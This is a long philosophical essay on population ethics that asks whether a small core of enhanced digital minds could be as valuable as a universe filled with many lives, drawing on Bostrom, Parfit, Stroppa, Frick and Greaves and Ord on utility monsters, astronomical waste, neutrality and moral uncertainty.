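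Recent research on digital minds has mostly concerned how many there will be or how much welfare they could have together. Caviola and Saad asked respondents how long after the first digital mind the collective welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion humans. Such forecasts don't show whether that capacity would be spread across a trillion ordinary minds or concentrated in a few minds with far greater capacity.

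*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that it can be hard to say where one morally important individual ends and another begins, because the same hardware and software may serve many different roles. Mogensen and colleagues identify a more basic problem, which is that scientists have many theories of what makes a system conscious, but few of what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant that are precise enough to apply to AI. Without such a theory, we can't say whether a digital mind enjoys anything, let alone whether it enjoys it 10¹⁷ times as much as we would.

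### Do extra resources stop helping?

Everyday experience suggests that welfare grows much more slowly than resources. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. If every tenfold increase in resources added one point to a person's welfare, someone who started at 10 would reach 27 with 10¹⁷ times the resources. A core that used all of FILLED's resources in this way would have less than three times its original value.

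Bostrom replies that advanced technology could create new ways to turn resources into welfare. Money cannot currently buy a bigger mind or a billion more years of experience, and it is "by no means clear" that these would bring sharply diminishing returns. This is a good reason not to rely on evidence about billionaires. Happiness tends to return to its average, but this may also be a feature of evolved minds that engineers could remove.

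However, a lack of evidence for falling returns does not show that returns stay constant over seventeen orders of magnitude. Returns could also fall for reasons besides human psychology. A mind may run out of new things to understand, or its parts may have to put more and more effort into communicating with one another.

Even at the speed of light, a signal needs about 40 milliseconds to cross a mind the size of the Earth. That is short compared with the 450-millisecond windows that may organize human vision, so a planet-sized mind might still have unified experiences at our speed. If it ran a million times faster, the same delay would feel like almost 12 hours. For a signal to cross it in what felt like 450 milliseconds, a mind running at that speed could be no more than about 135 metres across. A member of the core may therefore have to choose between being very fast and being very large.

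### A fair comparison with FILLED

Signal delays need not prevent a core from matching the biological version of FILLED. Bostrom estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star has as much computing power as 10²⁵ human brains. If welfare grows in proportion to computing power, a mind with the power of 10¹⁷ brains would reach the required level. One per cent of such a computer could run a million of these minds. A core around a single star would then have as much welfare as biological humans living around ten trillion stars.

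But in this comparison, only the core has advanced technology. If everyone in FILLED is also digital, the supercluster can support 10³⁸ human-sized minds at a time, and each of the core's million members needs 10³² times ordinary welfare to match them. Greater bliss doesn't close the gap if the people in FILLED can have it too. The core can match FILLED only if larger minds produce more welfare from the same resources, which requires a to be above 1, or if its members can use all the supercluster's resources without losing efficiency.

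Signals would take years to pass between the parts of a mind spread across several stars. If we limit each member to one planet-sized computer, the million members can use only a million of the supercluster's ten trillion stars, and *a* would have to be at least 1.28 for them to match the digital FILLED. If *a* were that high, a total utilitarian would have good reason to put a giant mind around every star, creating ten trillion of them instead of a million.

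## Whether a few great lives can replace many good ones

Suppose engineers solve the problems of speed, size and bliss, and give each of CORE's ten trillion members a welfare of 10¹⁸. CORE's total welfare then equals FILLED's, but we can still ask whether welfare concentrated in so few lives is worth as much as the same amount spread over 10³⁰ people.

### The utility monster

Robert Nozick raised a related problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total utility would have to give them everything, and the rest of us would be "sacrificed in the monster's maw".

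In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) replied that we cannot picture such a being. Billions of people would live on starvation rations, though a small fraction of the monster's resources would relieve them. For the total to be highest anyway, the monster's life must be millions of times as good as any life we know. The gap between that life and our best ones would have to resemble the gap between our best lives and those of barely conscious creatures, such as Plato's "contented oysters". Parfit added that if we could picture this god-like being, we might become less sure of our right to equality with it, just as we do not think lower animals have a right to equality with us.

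In 1984 Parfit called the monster a "deep impossibility", meaning it would require a major change in the laws of nature, but he allowed that even impossible cases partly test a moral principle. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), he instead said that we cannot test a principle with a case we cannot even imagine.

The later position is hard to defend. Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, points out that we may not be able to picture the vast population in the Repugnant Conclusion either. Yet we understand the claim that no number of drab lives would outweigh ten billion excellent ones, and we can understand equally well the claim that no amount of goodness in a single life would outweigh them.

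### Feeding a monster and creating one

Nozick's example involves taking things from people. *Negative Utility Monsters* attributes the objection's distinctive force to the apparent absurdity of letting one individual's interests override everyone else's. That requires other people whose interests are overridden, whereas an enhanced core might not deprive anyone.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish between super-beneficiaries that already exist and ones we could create. If they already exist, simple utilitarianism implies that we should give them all our resources and let humanity die out once we are no longer useful to them. Under theories that include rights, it is often wrong to take other people's possessions for this purpose, and giving away our own is admirable but optional. If they don't yet exist, creating them is a great opportunity on many views. Nicholas Agar has argued against creating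 them, because they would then have the strongest claim to scarce resources and humans would lose out. His argument is a good reason not to put a few enhanced members among a million ordinary ones, but it has little force if everyone in the core has the same enhancements.

Stroppa isolates the second situation with the Monstrous Conclusion, the claim that for any population, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. Since nobody else exists in that population, nobody loses anything and there is no inequality. Stroppa still expects most people to find it incredible that one being could be better than a hundred billion people with excellent lives and no pain, malice or domination.

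Most of the main theories imply it. The table shows how much welfare one being would need to match FILLED.

| View | Welfare needed |
|---|---|
| Total | 10³¹ |
| Critical-level, with c = 2 | 8 × 10³⁰ |
| Bounded, with K at a trillion and no background population | 10¹³ |
| Average, counting past humans | 6 × 10¹¹ |

Stroppa argues that person-affecting views also imply the conclusion, since the lone being could be someone who would also have existed in the larger population and gains enormously from the change.

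But CORE has ten trillion members, and our reaction to a single being may not carry over to them. Marcus Pivato has proposed a stronger principle: for every population size, some other population is better than any population of that size, however well off its members are. On this principle, a core of ten trillion could not be guaranteed to match all larger populations. Stroppa thinks the principle goes too far, because it is not monstrous to think that billions of flourishing beings could be better than any given larger group. This seems right, so someone can reject the Monstrous Conclusion without objecting to an enhanced core.

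### A ceiling on what one life can add

Stroppa's remedy is to limit how much one life can contribute. Asymptotic Prioritarianism is a form of prioritarianism on which a life's contribution keeps rising with its welfare but never reaches a fixed ceiling. Suppose a life with welfare w contributes:

g(w) = 1,000w ÷ (w + 1,000)

A life at welfare 10 contributes about 9.9, and a life at welfare 1,000 contributes 500. Every life contributes less than 1,000, however high its welfare. A population of 101 people at welfare 10 contributes exactly 1,000 in total, so it is better than any single life.

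This ceiling would also keep the enhanced core from matching FILLED. Its ten trillion members could contribute at most 10¹⁶ in total, about 10⁻¹⁵ of FILLED's value. CORE could match FILLED only if the ceiling were above 10¹⁸.

A ceiling has the strange consequence that no further gain to someone close enough to it, however large, can matter as much as a small gain to someone much worse off. Stroppa calls this the Absolute Priority Condition. With the formula above, raising someone from 10 to 11 adds about 0.98. A person at 1.03 million is already within 0.97 of the ceiling, so no further gain to that person could add as much.

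Stroppa argues that anyone who rejects the Monstrous Conclusion must accept something similar. Stroppa starts with a large population so miserable that some lone being would be better, then improves its members' lives in small steps until the population is no worse than any lone being, however well off. At some step, a small gain to one person must have mattered at least as much as any gain the lone being could receive.

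Stroppa makes this easier to accept by asking whether, before we feed a hungry child, we need to know how much Scrooge McDuck could gain from the same resources. But the example may persuade us because we doubt that another meal would do Scrooge much good, whereas here the better-off being would gain an immense amount. The ceiling also does not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by itself, so Stroppa suggests combining it with a critical level or diminishing returns to numbers.

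### Haydn and the oyster

We could also try to make a great life by extending a modest one. J. M. E. McTaggart compared a life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. Each hour of the second life adds a little value, so if it lasts long enough, its total value must exceed that of the first. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this repugnant, but saw no reason to think them right.

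Roger Crisp tells a better-known version in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), and BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces it. An angel offers a soul in heaven the life of Joseph Haydn, who will compose wonderful music and be successful, cheerful and popular, or the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is mild, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes, while Haydn will still die at 77. Suppose a year as the oyster is worth a millionth of a year as Haydn. If we add up the value of the years, the oyster has the better life after 77 million years, and a billion years as an oyster are worth about 13 lives as Haydn.

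*Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post subtitled "Be An Eternal Oyster", argues for choosing the oyster's life. Parfit would have refused it. He compared a "Century of Ecstasy" with a "Drab Eternity" that contains nothing bad and whose only good things are "muzak and potatoes". Each drab day would be worth living, but he held that no number of them could be as good for him as the century of ecstasy.

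If Parfit is right that some goods exceed any amount of lesser ones, the core's members might not need a welfare of 10¹⁸ each if they have a higher kind of good that people in FILLED lack. But people in FILLED have good lives and presumably already enjoy music, love and discovery, so the core's goods would have to be as far above these as Mozart is above muzak.

Parfit also saw that goods tend to differ in quality by small steps. Haydn's music is a little below Mozart's, other composers' music is a little below Haydn's, and so on down to muzak. It is hard to say where in this series no amount of the lesser music could make up for losing the better. Parfit admitted the view sometimes seemed crazy, but he saw no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

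### Adding moments and adding lives

Ordinary years can add up to a great life only if the billionth good year adds as much as the first. Adding up moments within a life may seem safer than adding up lives, because someone who puts up with a dull year for the sake of later good ones gets to enjoy them, whereas someone who makes a sacrifice for other people may get nothing back. This difference helps explain when benefits can make up for burdens, but it doesn't show that later years keep adding as much as earlier ones.

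On that question, adding lives looks more secure. A new person has had no good years yet, while someone a billion years old has had plenty. Forethought observes that it is much less controversial to say that the value of one part of a life depends on the rest of it than that the value of one life depends on other lives.

John Broome calls an approach "disuniting" if it counts every moment of experience separately. On such an approach, 10¹⁹ ordinary years add the same value whether one person lives them all or 10¹⁷ people live a century each. A defender of the core can use it to show that very long lives are extremely valuable, but it gives FILLED's many short lives just as much value.

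### Whether one person could last a billion years

Someone who lived for a billion years might change so much that we would hesitate to call them one person. Parfit distinguished two relevant psychological relations, strong connectedness and continuity. Strong connectedness requires many direct links, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. He suggested, as a rough standard, at least half as many links as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual person's life. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections, so you can be continuous with a past self you no longer remember or resemble.

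Suppose a member of the core loses half of their links to any past self every hundred years. After a thousand years, about one in a thousand of those links remains, and after ten thousand years effectively none do. The person is continuous throughout but strongly connected only over periods of about a century. If we counted each century of a life as a new person, a million members who never died would amount to ten trillion people over a billion years, the same number as in CORE, where people die and others replace them.

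However, there is no natural place to divide one person from the next, since we could start counting the centuries in any year. Whether we divide these lives makes no difference on the total view. It matters if we subtract a threshold once per life, and far more on the average view. Counting the population as a million lives at 10⁸ each would raise the average, including past humans, to about 838, while counting it as ten trillion lives at 10 each would raise the average only to 9.94. If people in FILLED also lived for a billion years, we would have to count each of them as one life too, and FILLED's average would rise to almost 10⁸.

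A member could remain more clearly the same person by changing less. A digital mind might keep every memory and the same character. But its later years would then be more like its earlier ones, which gives us more reason to doubt that they would add as much value.

### Counting duplicated and overlapping minds

Digital minds could also be hard to count at a single moment. If two computers run exactly the same happy life, there might be two experiences or only one. Unification is the view that there is only one. Bostrom argued against it in his 2006 paper "Quantity of Experience", holding that two brains in identical states have two experiences.

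Forethought notes that if we combine Unification with adding up welfare, an exact copy of a life adds nothing, but a copy in which one background object has a slightly different colour adds the full value of a life. If everyone in FILLED were an exact copy of one person with welfare 10, the whole future would be worth 10. If each copy then saw a wall painted in a slightly different shade, the value would rise to 10³¹, which is hard to believe for such a small change.

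Bostrom also argued that, even if Unification is false, a computer with unreliable or partly duplicated components could produce a fractional number of identical experiences. The number of experiences also does not settle the number of people. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a copied mind is a new person or another instance of the original.

Total welfare is also hard to calculate when minds overlap. Suppose two members of the core each have private experiences worth 4 and link their brains so that they share a single pleasure worth 6. Their total welfare is 14 if we count the pleasure once and 20 if we count it twice. The philosophers Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo have pointed out that our intuitions conflict. Counting it twice seems right if the two share little else, but counting it once seems right if they share nearly everything. In a larger group, A might share experiences with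 B, and B with C, while A and C share none. There may then be no correct count of the minds in the group.

The number of minds matters on views that average across people or limit what each person can contribute. It doesn't matter on a view that simply adds up experiences, though applying that view still requires counting the pleasures. With Stroppa's kind of ceiling set at 1,000, one mind with welfare of a million contributes 999. If we decide that it is a thousand linked minds with welfare of 1,000 each, they contribute 500,000 in total. A defender of the ceiling would need a theory of how to count minds before applying the ceiling to a digital core.

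### Goods that need several minds

Some good things seem to require more than one subject. Parfit counted the best relationships between people among the best things in life. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship may consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and that digital minds could have more of each than we do. A solitary mind could invent companions, but the friendship would be one-sided unless they felt something, in which case the mind would no longer be the only subject.

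A million people are enough for rich friendships if they are not too alike. A reader commenting on Forethought's replies suggests that a relationship with a clone would be less valuable than one with someone different. If so, even a civilization that wanted to repeat the best arrangement endlessly would have to copy communities instead of individuals. Since friendship makes people's lives better, its value should already be part of their welfare. The value of friendship is therefore a reason to doubt that a solitary mind could reach such high welfare, but it does not show that 10³⁰ people are better than ten trillion with the same total welfare.

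A variety of viewpoints is easier to imagine within one mind, which could hold rival theories and argue each side. But it might have the same blind spot whichever side it took. It could let parts of itself develop separately, although parts separate enough to disagree sincerely might be different subjects of experience.

Fairness gives us no reason to want more people. A lone being cannot have more or less than anyone else, and people who never exist are not deprived of a share. Fairness matters when an enhanced few live alongside others, and it then counts against diverting resources to a utility monster, a being that gains far more well-being from them than others would.

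Having many members can also protect the core from being destroyed. Suppose each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction each century. A lone mind would last 100,000 years on average, only a ten-thousandth of CORE's billion years. If a million members faced independent risks, about a thousand would die each century, and the others could replace them. A single large mind could get similar protection by keeping unconscious backups around several stars. However, a million people living in one city could all die in the same disaster, and if a mind's values had gone wrong, its backups might have the same fault.

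### Having many people's experiences in a few minds

On the Saturation View, experiences add less value as similar ones accumulate. Forethought supports applying the view to experiences instead of whole lives because a version based on lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over helping people who were worse off but lived like many others.

If experiences are the units, the formula does not depend on who has them. So it seems that a few minds could produce as much value as many, if they had the same experiences with the same welfare. This is an inference from the theory, and MacAskill does not draw it in the draft.

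If each experience reaches at most 10⁻²⁴ of the map of possible types, as assumed earlier, the few would need at least 10²⁴ experiences between them to reach all of it. CORE has 10²² experiences, so each member would need a hundred times as many as an ordinary person. A mind that ran a hundred times faster could have them in a century, setting aside Mogensen's doubts about felt time.

Filling the map takes many more experiences than reaching every part of it. If each cell needs 10³⁶ experiences to get halfway to its maximum, value is almost proportional to the number of experiences, and CORE would need 10³⁹ of them to match FILLED. Each member of CORE would then need 10²⁶ experiences, which is 10¹⁷ times as many as in an ordinary life, the same factor as on the total view.

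The experiences would also have to be very different. A hermit's contentment may depend on a temperament that would prevent him from enjoying a politician's triumph. To enjoy both, a mind would have to change its character over time or keep parts of itself separate. The more it did so, the stronger the case would be for counting it as several people.

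## Whether leaving the universe without minds is a waste

A small core leaves nearly all of the supercluster's stars with no conscious beings around them, however good the lives in the core are. Bostrom called the loss of the lives such resources could support "astronomical waste", a phrase that now covers two losses. He was originally writing about the loss from delay, because energy drains away while we wait to use it. Many later writers use the phrase for the value lost if nobody ever uses the resources. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term suggests keeping "astronomical waste" for delay and calling the second loss "astronomical stakes".

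### Delay and permanent loss

In the worked case, FILLED has 10²¹ births a year. If it starts a year late and ends on the same date, it loses a hundred million times as many lives as CORE ever contains, but only a billionth of its own total. The Forum's entry draws on a similar estimate by Paul Christiano. The cosmos is about ten billion years old, so we shouldn't expect it to lose more than about one part in ten billion of its potential value each year, or a billionth over a decade. A 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe in the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth of that value, which is a million times as much.

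Simple arithmetic shows why Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed. Suppose the probability of ever filling the supercluster is p, and that it would then stay filled for D years. If we wait t years and use the time to raise the probability by d, the expected number of filled years changes from pD to (p + d)(D − t). Waiting is worthwhile if:

t < dD ÷ (p + d)

If a valuable future would last a billion years, and waiting would raise the probability of achieving it by one percentage point, a wait of up to ten million years is worthwhile when that probability starts at 99 per cent. The limit rises to almost twenty million years when it starts at 50 per cent. This is consistent with Bostrom's estimate that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. Our choices could realistically cause delays of only years or decades, so for a total utilitarian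 even a slight effect on the probability matters more than any effect on the date.

A core that stays small for a while and then grows loses only time, provided it keeps the option to grow. Suppose each year brings a one-in-a-million chance of losing that option for good, perhaps because the machines adopt instructions that nobody can change. After ten million years, the chance that the core can still grow is about one in 22,000. The delay alone would lose only one per cent of FILLED's value, but the risk of losing the option loses nearly all of it in expectation. In the worked case, this risk reduces expected value more than the delay does whenever it exceeds about one in a billion per year. A total utilitarian should then want the core to grow sooner, unless growing sooner brings greater risks.

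### Whether a locked-in core is an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A core locked in at a million people does not meet the first condition. Even a civilization whose last conscious member had died might not meet it, if its machines count as intelligent life.

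The second condition depends on what we think the potential was. On the total view, the locked-in core keeps one part in 10¹⁷ of the value it could have had, which is about as drastic as a loss can be without extinction. On the bounded view with K at a trillion, it keeps 91 per cent. On the average view, counting only past humans, it gets 99 per cent of the available gain. Few people would call either of these last two losses drastic. A later version of the definition, which Mogensen quotes, refers to the potential for "desirable future development", which makes the dependence on values explicit. We have to judge the size of the loss before we can call a small core an existential catastrophe, so using the term can't show that the loss is great.

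Both definitions also concern the loss of potential, not the failure to use it. Suppose the core could grow at any time, but each of its ten million generations freely decides against it. Its history might contain exactly the same lives as that of the locked-in core. On the total view, the two histories would then be equally good, but only the locked-in core clearly fits the definitions.

Some people who worry about a galaxy run by unconscious digital minds still count it as a success if the machines do the unfulfilling work and all humans live in luxury, perhaps even a better outcome than a future without such machines. But if humans survive only as a very small population, they call it "tragic curtailment", whether those humans live in luxury or work as the machines' servants.

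CORE fits both descriptions. The verdicts differ because the first compares the outcome with a world that never built the machines, and the second with the best that humanity could have done. On the total view, CORE may fail even the first comparison. Ten billion people living without such machines would reach CORE's ten trillion lives in only 100,000 years. If they lasted longer and lived equally well, their history would be better than CORE.

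### What the charge of waste assumes

According to Bostrom, the loss is enormous if we value outcomes aggregatively, as the total view does, and do not discount welfare for coming later.

He adds that neither condition has to hold perfectly. For example, part of the good might be diversity, which may grow slowly once there are many people. The conclusion can still hold as long as some other significant part of the good adds up across people. This is true, but the loss may be much smaller. Suppose half of FILLED's value comes from total welfare and half from a rich culture that a million people could sustain in full. CORE would then have half of FILLED's value instead of almost none.

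Discounting matters here because distant stars take so long to reach. It would not change the ratio between two populations that existed at the same time. But suppose the core exists from now on, while FILLED's population appears only after 100 million years. A constant discount rate of about 0.00004 per cent a year would then cancel FILLED's whole advantage. Bostrom says his conclusion can accommodate "some degree" of discounting, but in this case the rate would have to be very low.

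Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, argues strongly against the steeper rates, at which welfare a few centuries away counts for almost nothing. At such a rate, the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars was far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. We could avoid this by discounting only from the present onwards, but then the value of an event would depend on when we assessed it. Someone might do what was best as assessed today, while knowing that, as assessed later, they ought to undo it. The far lower rate that would cancel FILLED's advantage barely affects a comparison across 2,000 years, but it would still make one death today about as bad as 10¹⁷ deaths 100 million years from now.

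### Neutrality about new lives

A better reply to the charge of waste is to deny that new happy lives add value. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe of two million happy beings to a universe of one million equally happy ones, but did not know how to argue with anyone who felt differently. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that the size of population a person likes is "purely a matter of taste", not a moral question, unless it affects how happy people are.

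On Narveson's reading of utilitarianism, we have a moral reason to do something only if it changes somebody's happiness. He imagines a king who tells his subjects that their general happiness is about to rise greatly. A city of extremely happy Martians is joining the country, so the average will go up, but none of the current subjects will be any happier. Narveson thinks the same is true of the birth of a happy child. It doesn't directly make anyone else happier, and it can't make the child happier than before, because the child didn't exist. This reasoning is behind his later slogan about making people happy rather than making happy people.

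The story is a stronger objection to averaging happiness than to adding it up. The Martians were already happy on Mars, so changing their citizenship added no happiness to the universe, whereas the birth of a happy person does. Narveson's comparison with promises is more persuasive. We ought to keep our promises, but it doesn't follow that we ought to make as many as possible. Similarly, the core's members might have every reason to make one another happy without having any reason to create 10³⁰ more happy people.

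Ordinary practice also supports neutrality. Many people saved by safer roads go on to have children, and the total welfare of all their descendants will generally be far greater than their own. Broome knows of no economist who includes the descendants' welfare when valuing road safety, and most of us would find it odd to include it.

### Survival for its own sake

If new lives add no value, we need some other explanation of why it would be bad for humanity to end peacefully. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, holds that humanity has final value and that the right response is to sustain it. As Mogensen explains, this view accounts for why many people want humanity to continue indefinitely but don't want as many people as possible to be alive at any given time. CORE would satisfy them, since it lasts for ten million generations.

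*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) describes two related proposals. Samuel Scheffler thinks the value of humanity gives us reasons to extend the chain of human generations under conditions in which people can flourish. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that extinction would wrong past people who made sacrifices for future generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if those generations exist and have good lives. A core of a million could satisfy both proposals.

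However, these arguments alone do not rebut the charge of waste, because humanity survives in FILLED too. If we give its survival some value S and add that to everyone's welfare, CORE is worth 10¹⁴ + S and FILLED 10³¹ + S, so the difference between them does not change. For CORE to reach 90 per cent of FILLED's value, S would have to be about 9 × 10³¹, or nine times the welfare of everyone in FILLED. Frick's argument supports a small core only if we also deny that the extra lives in FILLED make it better.

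The wish to conserve humanity might not support an enhanced core. Mogensen notes that people who have this wish will probably exclude descendants who have become radically alien. A being with 10¹⁷ times our welfare might have too little in common with us to count. Mogensen also asks whether humanity deserves this kind of loyalty, given its capacity for evil. Robert Nozick wrote that, after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be "a special tragedy".

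Fanciullo's own objection is about how much survival is worth. It starts with a future in which humanity continues indefinitely, with half of all lives barely worth living and half barely not worth living, so that total welfare is zero. Then one of the good lives becomes slightly bad. If survival is no longer better than extinction, its special value was tiny, since such a small change cancelled it. If survival is still better, we can keep worsening lives one at a time. At some point survival must stop being better, because Frick and the others do not want humanity to continue if everyone's life is bad. Fanciullo sees no principled way to locate that point, and finds the same problem if we call some of these outcomes incomparable with extinction.

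This objection seems too demanding. Anyone who values two things will struggle to say exactly how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. We can't name the number of extra deaths that would make it wrong to save a great library from a fire, but this doesn't show that libraries are worthless.

### Three tests for neutrality

The first test is that our choices affect which people will exist. A small change in when people meet or conceive leads to different children, so within a few generations two policies can produce entirely different populations. Bostrom infers that our present actions typically make no future person better or worse off. Suppose the core's founders could choose between a policy that leads to ten trillion people at welfare 10 and one that leads to ten trillion different people at welfare 1. On a strict person-affecting view, the second outcome is no worse, because none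 of the people at welfare 1 would have existed otherwise. That conclusion is very hard to believe. Looking back on his early papers, Narveson says Parfit's questions about such cases were one reason he returned to the subject.

Someone who is neutral about new lives can add the principle that, if the same number of people will exist either way, it is better if they are better off. This principle gives the right answer about the founders' choice, and someone who accepts it can still deny that FILLED is better than CORE. But they must also accept that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

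The second test concerns miserable lives. Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) defends the widely held view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create one just because it would be worth living. Narveson explains the difference by asking who would have a complaint. A miserable child would, because we have inflicted misery on them, but if we don't have a happy child, nobody exists whom we have failed to make happy.

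Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, finds that no defence of the asymmetry succeeds, and thinks we have a lot of reason to settle other planets and bring about trillions of happy lives, about as much as we would have to prevent trillions of miserable ones. Narveson's explanation concerns duties, so it does not rule out Pummer's view as a claim about value. It may show that leaving a planet empty breaks no duty, but not that filling it with happy people would be no better.

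The asymmetry may also seem to count against CORE. If one life in a million is miserable, those ten million lives make the outcome worse and the happy lives don't compensate, so an empty future looks better. Mogensen replies that this assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall, which people who are neutral about new lives have good reason to reject. Suppose one person exists at welfare 5, and adding two people at 1 is neutral. Adding one at −1 and one at 5 instead would be better, since one gains 4 and the other loses only 2. So adding that pair can't be worse than adding nobody.

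This reply relies on what Broome calls greedy neutrality, in which a supposedly neutral addition cancels out something bad. The third test is whether we can live with this, and Mogensen shows that the additions can cancel out good things too:

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | does not exist |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

C is better than B because it has the same two people, with a higher total and perfect equality. Adding someone at 5 is neutral, so C is not better than A, and therefore B can't be better than A either. Yet B differs from A only in that the first person is better off and there is a second person with a life worth living.

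This is a problem for anyone who defends a small core on Frick's grounds. Humanity's survival is supposed to be good and the core's ten trillion births neutral, but the births could cancel out the good of survival, so CORE might be no better than extinction. Frick has since suggested that whether one outcome is better than another may depend on which other outcomes are available. Mogensen doubts that this helps, because the same outcomes could arise naturally, without anyone choosing them.

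Broome thinks greedy neutrality has absurd consequences even for ordinary policy. Climate change will kill huge numbers of people, but it will also change how many people are ever born. If that change is neutral in the greedy way, it could cancel out the badness of the deaths, and we could no longer say that climate change is bad. Broome therefore gives up neutrality as a claim about goodness, although he finds it intuitive, and argues in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* that governments should not ignore how their policies affect the number of future people.

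Part of the intuition may still hold as a claim about responsibility. Broome suggests that a couple could do nothing wrong by deciding not to have a child, even if having one would make the world better. Similarly, the core's members might be free to leave the rest of the universe without minds, though FILLED might be far better than CORE.

### Whether waste needs a victim

Leaving stars unused can deprive people who already exist, even though it deprives no one who is never created. Bostrom considers a utilitarian who cares mainly about present people. If none of them will live long enough to use distant resources, sudden extinction would make each of them lose about 40 years of life on average, a disaster he compares in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. If they have even a one per cent chance of living long enough, perhaps because someone finds a way to stop ageing, their expected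 loss could be astronomical. This assumes that longer lives and greater mental powers would keep making them better off.

The core's own members could be victims in this sense. Shulman and Bostrom point out that existing digital minds could use extra hardware to run faster, and so fit more experience into each year. If the members are digital and the machines around them use whole stars only to build more machines, the million people alive at the time miss out on that extra experience.

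Caring about people now alive can reverse the argument that safety matters more than speed. Suppose a century's delay would reduce the risk of the core's destruction by one percentage point, but everyone now alive would die before the delay ended. Without the delay, each of them would have a one-in-ten chance of a greatly extended life worth 10⁷. A total utilitarian who hopes to fill the supercluster should wait. But for each person now alive, the extra safety is worth at most 0.1, while the chance of a longer life is worth about 10⁶.

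This complaint no longer applies once the members have all the resources that could improve their lives. Leaving the remaining stars unused then deprives nobody, so the charge of waste depends entirely on the value of lives that will never exist. The charge could still be correct, because the founders' choice showed that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. But the lack of a victim does affect what we can blame people for. Someone who throws away food while their neighbours go hungry has wronged them, whereas a farmer who leaves a field unplanted when everyone has enough to eat has wronged nobody, even if the field could have fed a larger village.

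## Choosing a population size when the views disagree

On the total view, FILLED is 10¹⁷ times as good as CORE. On the average view, the two are almost equally good if we leave out animals, and on a strict suffering-focused view, an empty future is better than both. Each view faces serious objections, so few people can be certain of any of them, but a civilization has to decide, before the debate is settled, whether to grow.

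Suppose, for illustration, that one of the core's founders has a credence (a degree of confidence from 0 to 1) of 0.4 in the total view, 0.1 in the critical-level view with c = 2, 0.2 in the average view, 0.2 in the bounded view with K at a trillion, and 0.1 in a view on which less suffering is always better. The simplest policy, known as My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory with the highest credence, which here means choosing FILLED. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, describe several problems with this policy. Someone whose favourite has a credence of only 0.1 might pick an option that they are 90 per cent sure is much worse. The policy's choice also depends on how we count theories. If we treat the total view about pleasure and the total view about satisfied desires as separate theories with 0.2 each, the total view loses its lead. Nobody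 who followed this policy would choose CORE, since none of the five views ranks it first.

### Letting the stakes count

Greaves and Ord prefer to treat uncertainty about theories like uncertainty about facts. For each option, we multiply its value on each theory by our credence in that theory, then add up the results. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends much the same rule for cases where we can compare amounts of value across theories. People lock their bicycles even though theft is unlikely on any given day, because losing the bicycle would be far worse than the effort of locking it. Similarly, a theory in which we have low credence can determine our choice if much more is at stake on that theory.

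The total and average views would conflict if lives in FILLED had welfare 9 instead of 10. Average welfare, including past humans, would be 9.94 with CORE and 9 with FILLED, so CORE would be better by 0.94 on the average view. On the total view, FILLED would be better by about 9 × 10³⁰. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in the average view and 0.01 in the total view should still choose FILLED, unless one unit of average welfare counts for as much as about 10²⁹ units of total welfare.

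Greaves and Ord show that this happens quite generally. As the number of possible people grows, the amount at stake on the total view grows without limit, while the opposing stakes on average, bounded and person-affecting views stay finite. So for any credence in the total view above zero, and any fixed exchange rate between theories, a large enough population makes the total view's ranking prevail. They call this "overpowering". Someone torn between the total and average views is therefore most likely to follow the total view when the population is already huge, because one more below-average life then hardly lowers the average. This reverses Hurka's idea, which lies behind bounded views, that extra people matter most when there are few.

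The theory that prevails may be a close relative of the total view, because credences in several critical-level theories work like a single credence in one theory whose critical level is their credence-weighted average. The founder's credences of 0.4 in the total view and 0.1 in c = 2 are equivalent to a credence of 0.5 in a critical level of 0.4. Lives at 10 are far above that level, and the combined theory would count against FILLED only if the founder's second critical level were above 50 instead of 2.

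Much smaller futures than FILLED can produce the same effect. In one of Greaves and Ord's examples, the present generation gives up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity can otherwise expect another million years with seven billion people per century, the net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. In another example, people accept a 10 per cent lower quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets, and that ratio is a hundred million.

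However, Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that asymmetric views, which give suffering extra weight, are also unbounded. The stakes on those views grow with the population too, so the total view need not outweigh them.

### Finding a common unit

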